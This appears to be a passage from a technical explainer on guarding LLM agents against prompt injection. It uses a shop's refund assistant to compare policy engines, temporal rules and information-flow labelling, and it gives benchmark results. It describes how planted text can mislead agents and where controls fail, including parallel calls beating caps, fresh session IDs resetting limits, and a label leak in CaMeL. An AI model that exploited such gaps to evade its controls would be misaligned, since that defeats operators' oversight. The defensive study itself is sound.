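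During a task, ActGov first works out from the user's request which tools the job needs. It then describes each proposed call in predefined fields, such as whether the tool is risky, whether an approval is outstanding and where an argument came from. Ordinary software applies the fixed rules to those fields. Untrusted text can't add a rule, but it could still cause harm by making the fields wrong, because a model fills in some of them. If planted text causes that model to record a stranger's address as coming from Ada, the rules may allow the email. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover this error because it assumes the fields are correct.

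Zhang and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties and ignore malicious ones. ActGov kept successful attacks at or below 0.7% throughout. The next table gives its results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the four models, alongside those of the earlier systems.

| System | Test and model | Successful attacks, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
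|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 office tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | One planted email; no rate | 70% → 60% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |

The newer model followed far fewer planted instructions even without a policy, so a policy can prevent fewer attacks and the tasks it leaves unfinished matter more. Suppose one in a hundred of the shop's tickets contained an attack and the AgentDojo results carried over. In 10,000 tickets, ActGov would stop about six attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the assistant would complete about 1,200 fewer tasks. A clerk can finish those tasks by hand, so ActGov would be worth using if each attack could empty the customer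 database, but not if each could only win a refund of 45 euros.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Progent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On AgentDojo it completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks, more than ActGov, and let 0.8% of attacks through. On AgentDyn it completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe the version they tested as using predefined privileges, so it may not have adapted its rules during a task as Shi and colleagues intended.

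ActGov also struggles with unfamiliar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, it completed 10.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, though no attacks succeeded. It did better when its rules were developed and tested on the same benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark by task-attack pair, so a task in the test half could have appeared in the development half with a different attack. A shop whose tickets change from month to month should expect results somewhere between the two, and it would need to revise the rules when new kinds of request arrive.

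### Combining fixed and generated rules

The shop can combine both approaches by writing permanent limits by hand, such as the 100-euro cap and the match with the open ticket, and letting a model write narrower permissions for each task. In Cedar, the permanent limits should be `forbid` rules. If they were only conditions in a `permit` rule, a misled model could add a broader `permit` rule beside it, as the developer of the refund screen did by accident.

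Progent supports a similar arrangement with "generic" policies, which it applies before the generated ones. It blocks any call that a generic policy forbids, whatever rules the model writes. It also lets through any call that a generic policy explicitly allows, without checking the generated rules, so the shop should reserve such permissions for tools that are safe in every task, such as a search of the public returns guide.

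Generated rules would add little for the refund tool, because its fixed rule already depends on the ticket. They are more useful for `send_email`, where the right recipient varies with Ada's request. A generated rule could permit one email to the courier's address she typed, while a permanent rule blocks attachments in any email to an outside company.

### The same call can be right or wrong

Whether an email is safe depends on where its information came from as well as who receives it. Suppose the assistant proposes to email c-318: "Your kettle has a faulty thermostat, which affects everything we sold in March." The email is helpful if the model took this from a recall notice on the shop's website, but it is a leak if the model took it from a confidential memo that Ada may read and customers may not.

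The principal, tool, ticket and arguments are identical for both emails, so a rule that checks only these must treat them the same. The shop could search the text for words from the memo, but the model can paraphrase the memo. A generated policy doesn't help either, because Ada asked for the customer to be answered. The decision point needs the emails' provenance, the record of which inputs may have influenced them, to tell them apart.

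The refund rule also cannot stop a second 45-euro payment on the same ticket, because the second request looks the same as the first.

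## Writing rules that depend on earlier calls

To refuse a second 45-euro refund on ticket t-5012, the decision point needs the session's history, a record of earlier calls and their results. A temporal policy states the condition on that history in the policy file, and the policy engine keeps the record. The shop could instead count refunds in its own software and pass the number to Cedar as a context field, but with ten such rules, its policy would again be scattered through its code.

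Most rules of this kind concern order, counts or totals. The shop might want these:

- A refund of more than 50 euros needs a supervisor's approval from the past hour.
- The assistant may export at most five reports an hour.
- Ada may refund at most 1,000 euros a day.

### Dogwood and the approval rule

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 as an open-source extension of Cedar. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds a `temporal` block for conditions on previously recorded events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter checks these conditions against the history and puts the result into a context field. Cedar then evaluates the policy as usual.

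AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event. The engine records a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when a rule denies the call or the tool fails. All three contain the call's arguments, but only a response contains the result. The main operators work on these events:

| Operator | Meaning | Use at the shop |
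|---|---|---|
| `formerly within w B` | A matching event *B* happened in the last *w* | Refund only a customer whom `get_customer` returned in the last ten minutes |
| `A since within w B` | *B* happened in the last *w*, and *A* has held at every event after it | Refund only if no refund has completed since the last approval |
| `count` | The number of matching events in a time window | At most five exports in an hour |
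| `sum` | The total of one argument over the matching events | At most 1,000 euros in 24 hours |

AWS's *Temporal policies* illustrates `formerly` with an agent that sells shares. The agent may call `SellShares` only if an `ApproveSale` call returned within the previous hour, for the same stock and the same number of shares, with `approved` set to true in its output. Suppose an `ApproveSale` call approves the sale of 100 shares in one company at 10:00. At 10:40 the agent may sell those 100 shares, but not 120 shares in that company or 100 shares in another. At 11:05 it may no longer make the approved sale, because the approval is more than an hour old.

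The rule looks for a response because a request would show only that the agent had asked for approval. It checks for `approved` in the output because the model writes the inputs of its own calls and could otherwise approve itself. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) presents seven rules for a banking agent, and its approval rule checks an input field. That is safe only if the model can't call the approval tool with a value it chose.

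The shop already has a `permit` rule for refunds of up to 100 euros. A second `permit` rule that asked for approval would restrict nothing, because permissions add up. The shop needs a `forbid` rule with an exception:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount_eur > 50 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"approve_refund"::response{
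    eventResource: resource,
    input.customer: context.input.customer,
    input.amount_eur: context.input.amount_eur,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

Here `approve_refund` is a new tool that shows the proposed refund to a supervisor and returns her answer. However, the rule lets the assistant reuse an approval. If she approves 80 euros for c-318 at 10:00, the assistant can pay 80 euros at 10:10 and another 80 at 10:20. AWS solves this with the `since` operator, which makes an approval valid only until the next refund completes.

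### Three transfers at once

Agents often send several calls in parallel, and a rule that works for calls in sequence can then fail. InfoQ reports AWS's example of three transfers of 2,000 dollars under a cap of 5,000 dollars. Suppose the rule adds each proposed transfer to the total of completed ones. If the agent sends the transfers one after another, the third would bring the total to 6,000 dollars, so the rule refuses it. If the agent sends all three before any has completed, the result depends on which events the rule adds up:

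| Transfer | Completed responses plus this transfer | Requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000, allow | 2,000, allow |
| Second | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000, allow | 4,000, allow |
| Third | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000, allow | 6,000, refuse |
| Money sent | 6,000 | 4,000 |

Ada's twenty parallel refunds broke her daily cap in the same way. Adding up the requested amounts reserves the money in the same step as the check, as long as the engine handles one request at a time. AWS's gateway accepts only one authorization request at a time per session. However, a transfer counts towards the cap even if the bank later rejects it. For a spending cap, this error is better than overspending, since at worst a clerk has to make a payment by hand.

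Single-use approvals are harder to enforce. The history already includes the current request, so a rule that required "no refund request since the approval" would count that request and refuse every refund. AWS's version therefore checks for completed refunds, so two refunds sent together could both use the same approval. AWS advises developers to wait for a response before sending a call that depends on it, but a misled model may not wait. The shop can add a `forbid` rule that applies when the session contains more than one refund request for the same customer. If each ticket has its own session, that rule also stops the second 45-euro payment.

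The export limit is also easy to get wrong. Because the count includes the current request, the rule must refuse when the count exceeds five, not when it reaches five. The hour is a sliding window, so after exports at 9:00, 9:10, 9:20, 9:30 and 9:40, the assistant can make another just after 10:00. A counter that reset on the hour would allow five exports at 9:59 and five more at 10:00. The daily cap also uses a sliding window, so it limits spending to 1,000 euros in any 24 hours, the longest window AWS allows. Dogwood's roadmap includes windows tied to the clock.

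### Which history a rule can see

AWS keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session identifier. A new identifier starts an empty history, so an assistant that has reached a limit of five exports could make five more in a new session. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

How much this matters depends on who can set the identifier. The support assistant's software attaches it to each request and the model can't change it, so text in a ticket can't make the model change it. A coding agent that can write programs and use the access token could send every request under a new identifier.

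The shop also has to decide how much work belongs to one session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends one session per conversation for most agents. If each ticket had its own session, twenty tickets would give Ada twenty separate caps of 1,000 euros. A single session for all her work would enforce one cap, but her parallel tickets would have to go through the gateway one at a time. The rule against second refunds would also stop her from refunding both orders when a customer complained about two on the same day. The shop may do better to keep the daily cap in the refund server, which also handles the refunds Ada makes by hand.

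Each history belongs to one user and one session. AWS combines the session identifier with the caller's identity, so Ada and Ben have separate histories even if their software sends the same identifier. If the supervisor approved a refund through the gateway under her own login, the approval would be recorded in her history, which Ada's rule can't access, so `approve_refund` has to be a tool that Ada's assistant calls. AWS's `count` operator also can't distinguish two approvals by one person from approvals by two people, so a tool that needs two signatures must itself check that they came from different people.

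### What temporal rules give up

Software can analyse a set of Cedar rules and prove, for example, that none of them lets the assistant refund more than 100 euros. This analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS built a separate language, according to InfoQ. But the shop's 100-euro limit is a `forbid` rule in plain Cedar, which no other rule can override, so a proof of the limit from the plain rules alone still holds after the shop adds temporal ones.

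Analysis would be useful because these rules are easy to get wrong. AWS wants its banking agent to check a recent price before each trade, stay below 60,000 dollars per session and get approval for any trade over 25,000 dollars. But in the post, these are separate `permit` rules for the same action, and satisfying any one of them is enough, so a recent price check would allow a 30,000-dollar trade that nobody had approved. The spending cap also adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of from trades. AWS's documentation avoids the first mistake by using `forbid` rules for limits on counts and totals.

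An engine that evaluates these rules has to store events, and checks can take longer as the log grows. AWS limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies and each policy to three temporal operators. It released Dogwood's original interpreter for testing only and has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine. A company that runs its own engine needs trustworthy timestamps, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. It also has to decide how long to keep the log, since the recorded arguments can contain personal data.

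### Sapien and permitted sequences

The shop could describe the whole sequence of calls that a task may involve, instead of writing a separate rule for each forbidden order of calls. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with regular expressions, a notation programmers normally use to match patterns in text. A model writes a policy for each task before any outside text arrives, as in Conseca, an earlier system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, who also co-wrote *Sapien*.

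For Ada's request to refund the customer on ticket t-5012, the policy might be:

```
read_ticket(id="t-5012")@ticket
  . search_guide*
  . issue_refund(customer=PREDICATE(is_on_ticket),
                 amount_eur=PREDICATE(is_price_paid))
```

The dot means "then", and the star means "any number of times". The assistant must read the ticket before it does anything else, and it may then search the returns guide any number of times. `@ticket` stores the result of the first call, and the two predicates, which are short Python functions, use that result to check the refund's arguments. Because `issue_refund` appears once without a star, a second refund doesn't fit the pattern.

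Two more operators allow a choice between steps and let independent subtasks interleave. Interleaving can make it unclear which part of the pattern a call belongs to. In one example, the agent must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both jobs begin with a search of the inbox. Sapien keeps both interpretations open when the agent searches, and when the agent then forwards a message, it drops any interpretation in which that message didn't come from the search for the invoice.

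Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", don't state the steps they require. Sapien handles these by leaving part of the pattern blank and generating it after the agent has fetched the list. This permits much less than allowing every tool from the start. Anyone who can edit the list can still add a harmful task, but the user has in effect let that person contribute to the instructions.

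Tiffany and colleagues used a stricter security test than the AgentDojo evaluations of Progent and ActGov. They assumed that an attacker already controlled every call the agent proposed, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. This measures the policy's protection without counting the model's own resistance to attacks. Across four models, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, while a simple list of allowed tools for each task ruled out 83–87%.

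The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools, where the attacks misused tools that the task needed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32.4%. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a summary, and a check on call order can't recognise such attacks.

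The agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without a policy. On AgentDojo they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, and on a Toolathlon subset they completed 43 of 80 runs instead of 45. Some of the failures came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer hadn't seen. One policy was written for a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury".

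Speed is a bigger problem for the shop. Sapien took 43 to 100 seconds to write each AgentDojo policy, depending on the model. For a clerk with fifty tickets a day, that would add 36 to 83 minutes of waiting. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar tasks, which would suit a shop where many tickets are about broken goods.

### LEANGUARD and rules with proofs

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to writing rules. A model drafts them from the company's written policy and people correct them. After that the rules stay fixed. They are programs in Lean, a language that is also used to write mathematical proofs a computer can check.

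LEANGUARD has permits and forbids, as Cedar does, and adds requirements. It allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

If AWS's banking rules were requirements, a recent price check could not replace an approval. The last condition also differs from Cedar, which skips a rule it can't evaluate.

Three operators refer to earlier events. `PREVIOUS` checks the last relevant event, `ONCE` checks any earlier event, and `SINCE` works like Dogwood's operator of the same name. A rule can apply these operators to the events for one user, one conversation or one resource. The shop could therefore limit refunds per order and per clerk without using the same session boundary for both.

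To handle parallel calls, LEANGUARD records a reservation before it runs a tool. If a $2,000 transfer times out and nobody knows whether the bank made it, the money stays reserved. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

Sankar and colleagues proved that LEANGUARD's evaluator gives the answer that the rules' logical definition requires for every possible history. The proof doesn't show that the rules are sensible or that the facts supplied to them are true, so if a rule sets the wrong refund limit, the evaluator will still apply that limit.

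They tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The tau2-bench benchmark simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. DTap tests agents against indirect prompt injections and against direct attacks, which come in the user's message. In the runs shown in the next table, LEANGUARD returned the broken rule and a hint whenever it refused a call.

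| Measure | No guard | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, all tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| DTap, direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap, indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap, ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On tau2-bench, the unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LEANGUARD they made none, because by design it runs only the calls that its rules allow. The overall drop in completed tasks is small enough to be chance. When refusals came without a hint, success fell further, to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

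Sankar and colleagues also ran 40 retail tasks four times each with the 4-billion-parameter model. Here, however, success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One cause may be a rule that stopped 158 calls by letting a customer modify an order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The shop's rule against second refunds could have the same effect if it blocked customers with good reason to ask for one.

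The DTap figures provide little evidence about rules that depend on earlier calls, because the agents in that test could read data but not change it. This restriction stopped most attacks, but also most useful work. Telecom is a fairer test of its effect on useful work, because ordinary tasks there rarely need changes. The success rate of direct attacks on Telecom fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while task completion stayed at about 75%. LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount.

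Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the refused one. If 60 of an account's 100 units are spent and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can return 40. In a replay of the tau2-bench runs, the search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 calls refused because of their arguments, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method, which is a safe correction. Changing an amount is riskier, since a customer who is owed 70 euros may not accept 40.

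### Rules about what the model has read

The shop can also use call history to stop the assistant from reading both the staff rota and the leases in one session. AWS uses two `forbid` rules for calls that exclude each other. One would block the leases after a request for the rota, and the other would block the rota after a request for the leases. With only one rule, the assistant could still read the files in the other order. Even with both rules, Ada could open each file in a separate session and compare them herself.

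AWS describes a related rule that bars a healthcare agent from calling outside services for the rest of a session once it has read a patient's record. A similar rule at the shop would stop the assistant from emailing customers after it reads the confidential memo about the kettle's thermostat. This would prevent a leak, but would also block an email that quotes the public recall notice or one about a late parcel. The history shows that the model read the memo, but not whether the memo influenced the email. A rule can take that influence into account only if labels follow the data from the memo into whatever the model writes.

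## Controlling where data goes after the model has read it

Ada may read the confidential memo about the kettle's thermostat and may email customer c-318, but she may not email the memo to c-318. The decision point checks the first permission when the assistant opens the memo and the second when it sends the email, but neither check tests whether the memo may go to c-318.

Information-flow control makes that comparison. Software attaches labels to data, keeps them attached when a program or model combines the data, and checks them before any data leaves the system. Dorothy Denning set out a mathematical model for this in 1976, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places several recent defences for agents in the same tradition.

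### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have written any of it. Anything made from two inputs *x* and *y* may go only to people who may read both:

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

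A result that combines two inputs counts as trusted only if both inputs are trusted. An action therefore carries the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels, which can be stricter than any one of those labels. For example, if clerks and c-318 may read one text, and clerks and the courier may read another, only clerks may read a summary of both.

Nobody can yet tell exactly which inputs influenced a model's output, so Costa and colleagues' basic method gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context. They then apply two rules before each tool call:

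- A consequential action, such as a payment or an email, needs a trusted label.
- Data may go only to recipients whom its secrecy label lists.

Suppose the assistant reads an email from an outside address, then the record of customer c-318, and then tries to send a message. The outside email contains nothing confidential, so anyone may read it, but a stranger wrote it. Only clerks and c-318 may read the record, and the shop wrote it. The two rules give these results:

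| What the model has read | Who may receive the output | Trust | Message to c-318 | Message to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's request | Anyone | Trusted | Allow | Allow |
| Ada's request and the record | Clerks and c-318 | Trusted | Allow | Refuse: secrecy |
| Ada's request and the outside email | Anyone | Untrusted | Refuse: trust | Refuse: trust |
| All three | Clerks and c-318 | Untrusted | Refuse: trust | Refuse: trust and secrecy |

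The last row stops the model from sending the record to a stranger, even if the model obeys a prompt injection in the outside email. It also blocks an honest reply to c-318. The shop could allow that reply and still protect the record by dropping the trust rule for emails and keeping the secrecy rule. An injection could then make the assistant send c-318 a false or abusive message, but could not make it reveal the record to anyone else.

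The secrecy label also determines which of the two emails about the faulty thermostat can go to c-318. The label allows the email based on the public recall notice, which anyone may read, but blocks the one based on the memo, which only staff may read.

All this depends on correct data labels. Some labels can come from existing information, as when Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients. An organization with many old tools may not be able to label everything at once, and *APPA* (2026) describes a system that accepts both labelled and unlabelled tools.

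### How FORGE computes labels

FORGE is a monitor that derives labels from a provenance graph. Palumbo and colleagues first posted the work under the title *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event in the graph, and FORGE links each new event to every earlier event that may have influenced it. For instance, it links a model's reply to every message in the history that the model received.

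Rules in Datalog then spread labels along the links. For the shop, they might look like this:

```
Untrusted(e) :- OutsideText(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).

Secret(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event untrusted if it depends on another untrusted event. This rule is recursive, meaning it can apply to its own conclusions, so it works over any number of steps. If the assistant summarises the customer record, passes the summary to a second agent and emails that agent's translation, the email still carries the secret label.

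In the shop's example, the outside email is event 2, the record is event 3 and the proposed message is event 4. FORGE pauses the message until the graph contains everything that led to it. The policy engine finds that event 4 depends on events 2 and 3, labels it both untrusted and secret, and derives `Deny`. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. If the rules derived only `Allow`, the message would go out. If they derived neither, a default setting would apply.

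A missing link would leave an influence out of the policy's checks, whereas an unnecessary one can only cause extra refusals under rules like these. The last rule above is also too broad, because it blocks a reply to c-318 for being outside the company even though c-318 is allowed to read the record. To allow the reply, the shop would need to compare the recipient with the list of permitted readers.

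Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. One policy used Costa and colleagues' labels and refused consequential actions once the context contained untrusted text. The other, a provenance policy, checked where each argument came from. Under this policy, a model that had read untrusted text could still send an email, but only if the user had asked for that kind of action and the address appeared in the user's request or in records the operator maintains. When the user asked to delete the largest file, the policy itself found the largest file in the listing and refused to delete any other.

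Each setting covered 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, repeated five times. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which makes attacks less effective.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
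| FORGE with the label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without these, the success rates were 0.3% for the label policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. In all the remaining successful attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check.

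The model completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy as under the label policy, with about the same security. It completed even more with the simple list of tools, but over three times as many attacks got through. The provenance policy could also let the shop's secrets out. Its rule for destinations checks who chose the address, so an email quoting the memo would pass if Ada had typed the address. The shop would still need the rule on permitted readers.

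### Planning without reading untrusted text

The label policy's 33.2% comes from an ordinary agent, in which one model reads everything and chooses every action. After that model reads an outside email, software can't rule out that the email influenced the next action it proposes, so the only way to guarantee safety is to refuse that action. If the model that chooses the actions never sees the email, a policy can allow more actions and still guarantee safety.

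FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, does this by hiding values from the model. When a tool returns text with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To forward the courier's reply to c-318, the model calls `send_email` with c-318's address and the name `#read_email_0`, and the software inserts the text. The courier's words end up in the message but can't have affected the choice of tool or recipient. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message body.

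When the agent has to know what the text means, FIDES passes the variable to a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. FIDES stores the quarantined model's answer in another variable, which carries the combined label of the model's inputs. *SPA* (2026), which describes a similar system, points out that an attacker therefore can't use the quarantined model to turn untrusted text into trusted text.

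CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025, published in 2026), goes further. Its planning model turns the user's request into a program, and a special interpreter runs the program and tracks labels. For a request to refund c-318 if the courier admits damaging the kettle, the program might be:

```python
mail = read_email(sender="courier")
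damaged = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does the courier admit the damage?", mail, answer="yes or no")
if damaged == "yes":
    issue_refund(customer="c-318", amount_eur=45)
```

Whoever wrote the email can influence the answer, and therefore whether the refund happens. They can't change the amount or the customer, or add a call to `run_report`, because the program was complete before any software opened the email. A strict policy would still refuse this refund, since it depends on untrusted text. FIDES can make an exception for answers limited to yes or no, because one bit is too small to carry new instructions. The exception seems reasonable for a refund of 45 euros but not for one of 45,000, because a wrong answer would be expensive.

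*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured how much protection comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan might already include the call that the attacker wanted, such as a payment, so planning first was not enough.

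One exception was a task that said to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that accepted an instruction for each available tool, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. An attack succeeded this way when the label checks were off.

The next table combines Costa and colleagues' results with CaMeL runs by Garby and colleagues, who also built their own agent, Randori. Costa and colleagues' task figures are averages over AgentDojo's four sections.

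| Agent | Model and test | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels | GPT-4o, all of AgentDojo | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 → 0 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, all of AgentDojo | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 → 0 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2, banking only | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2, banking only | Always on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

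Hiding values made FIDES perform worse than the ordinary agent without a policy, but better when both had to obey one. FIDES also benefited from a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the policy. The zeros for Costa and colleagues' agents need some caution because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real business doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose.

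Turning on CaMeL's checks eliminated one successful attack in about 240 completed runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The checks seem hard to justify on those results if the benchmark's attacks are typical. They seem more worthwhile if the shop expects attackers who study its plans, because the checks apply however persuasive the planted text is.

FIDES restricts data that moves directly into a call, but someone who sees which calls the agent makes can still infer something about the data. If the assistant emails a courier only when c-318 has spent over 1,000 euros, sending the email reveals that fact regardless of what the email contains.

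CaMeL tries to cover such cases, but Garby and colleagues found a leak. Suppose a program sets `big_spender` to true, changes it to false if the customer has spent less than 1,000 euros, and then emails a stranger if it is still true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it to false. For a big spender, the program never makes that change, so the variable keeps its public label and the email goes out. Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of mistake, but the proof assumes that the labels on the data and the checks on the tools are correct.

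As an alternative to strict separation, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that has read untrusted data call tools, but the model's labels limit which calls go through. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a single agent, whose code a compiler checks for forbidden data flows, and reports completing roughly the same share of tasks as CaMeL. One attack in its AgentDojo tests counted as successful because the agent quoted a hotel review that recommended a rival hotel. The user was allowed to read the reviews, so no label could have forbidden the quote.

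### When labels spread to everything

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels accumulate. If Ada uses one conversation all morning, by noon the assistant has read dozens of tickets from strangers and records of many customers. Everything it writes is then labeled untrusted, and no customer may receive any of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and notes that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels.

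The halved completion rates above support the objection, and so does *Agent-Sentry* (2026). On *Agent-Sentry*'s own benchmark, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of ordinary tasks. It completed none for the three agents that handled GitHub, shopping and daily life, because its planner couldn't describe those tasks as a complete program in advance.

Some of the lost tasks should fail, however. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a rule against following untrusted instructions forbids. Costa and colleagues inspected FIDES's failures and judged that most were intended. The shop then has to recover the useful tasks among the remaining failures, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

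#### Tracking smaller pieces

Starting a new conversation for each ticket keeps one customer's record out of the next customer's ticket, and it also stops labels from carrying over. Notes that the assistant keeps between tickets still need labels. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares giving every note the strictest label from its session with labelling each note according to the passages that support it. The first method never misses anything that influenced a note, but it makes interactive agents impractical. The second is far more usable, but an attacker can write text that obscures which passage a note came from, and the note may then get too weak a label.

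Other methods estimate which inputs had a real influence on the model's answer. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that finds these messages and generates the answer again from them alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model generates it without the other messages, but this takes extra model calls.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which compares wording and meaning to trace influence even through a paraphrase. On its developers' own benchmark, it found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score on the two measures was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. That accuracy would help an investigator after an incident. But if NeuroTaint were used as a barrier, it would miss about one flow in fifteen, and an attacker could look for wording it misses.

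#### Hiding more from the planner

Variables keep labels out of the conversation, but the planner must then work without seeing the data. It may confuse variable names or need extra calls to the quarantined model, which take time and money. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a task completion rate 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's when neither had to obey a policy. With o1 the gap was only 6.3 points, so the loss is probably smaller with newer models.

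Tasks that can unfold in many ways remain difficult. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner couldn't see the screen before writing its plan, so it had to prepare for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The method suits a refund, which follows a few predictable steps, much better than an open-ended search through a supplier's website.

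#### Releasing data deliberately

The shop can also remove a label on purpose. Declassification lets more people read data, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier research that classifies releases by what is released, who may release it, where and when. For example, the shop might let the product safety manager release the description of the thermostat fault in emails to kettle buyers once the recall is public.

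Randori's planner may endorse certain data, or mark it as trusted, but only while it writes the plan, before it has read anything from outside. Endorsement explains much of Randori's high completion rate. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited the same endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

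Systems differ on whether a model may approve a release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model sees only the protected records and the proposed output, and judges whether the output is safe. The paper reports very low leakage but acknowledges that a wrong judgment can leak data. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each word of the input affected the output and gives that estimate to a model that decides whether to allow the release. Agent libOS lets such a classifier block a release or send it to a person, but never approve it. Similarly, in *SafeFlow* (2026), only an explicit release rule can remove a label, not a model's explanation. For customer records, a rule or a person seems safer, because an attacker can craft the text that the approving model reads.

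#### Using probabilities

A label either applies to a document or doesn't, but the shop may only suspect that a document contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) attaches probabilities to uncertain facts like this and calculates an upper limit on the chance of a leak.

In their example, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. An agent runs A through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with B and sends it out. If these facts are independent, A still contributes sensitive data with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is

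0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

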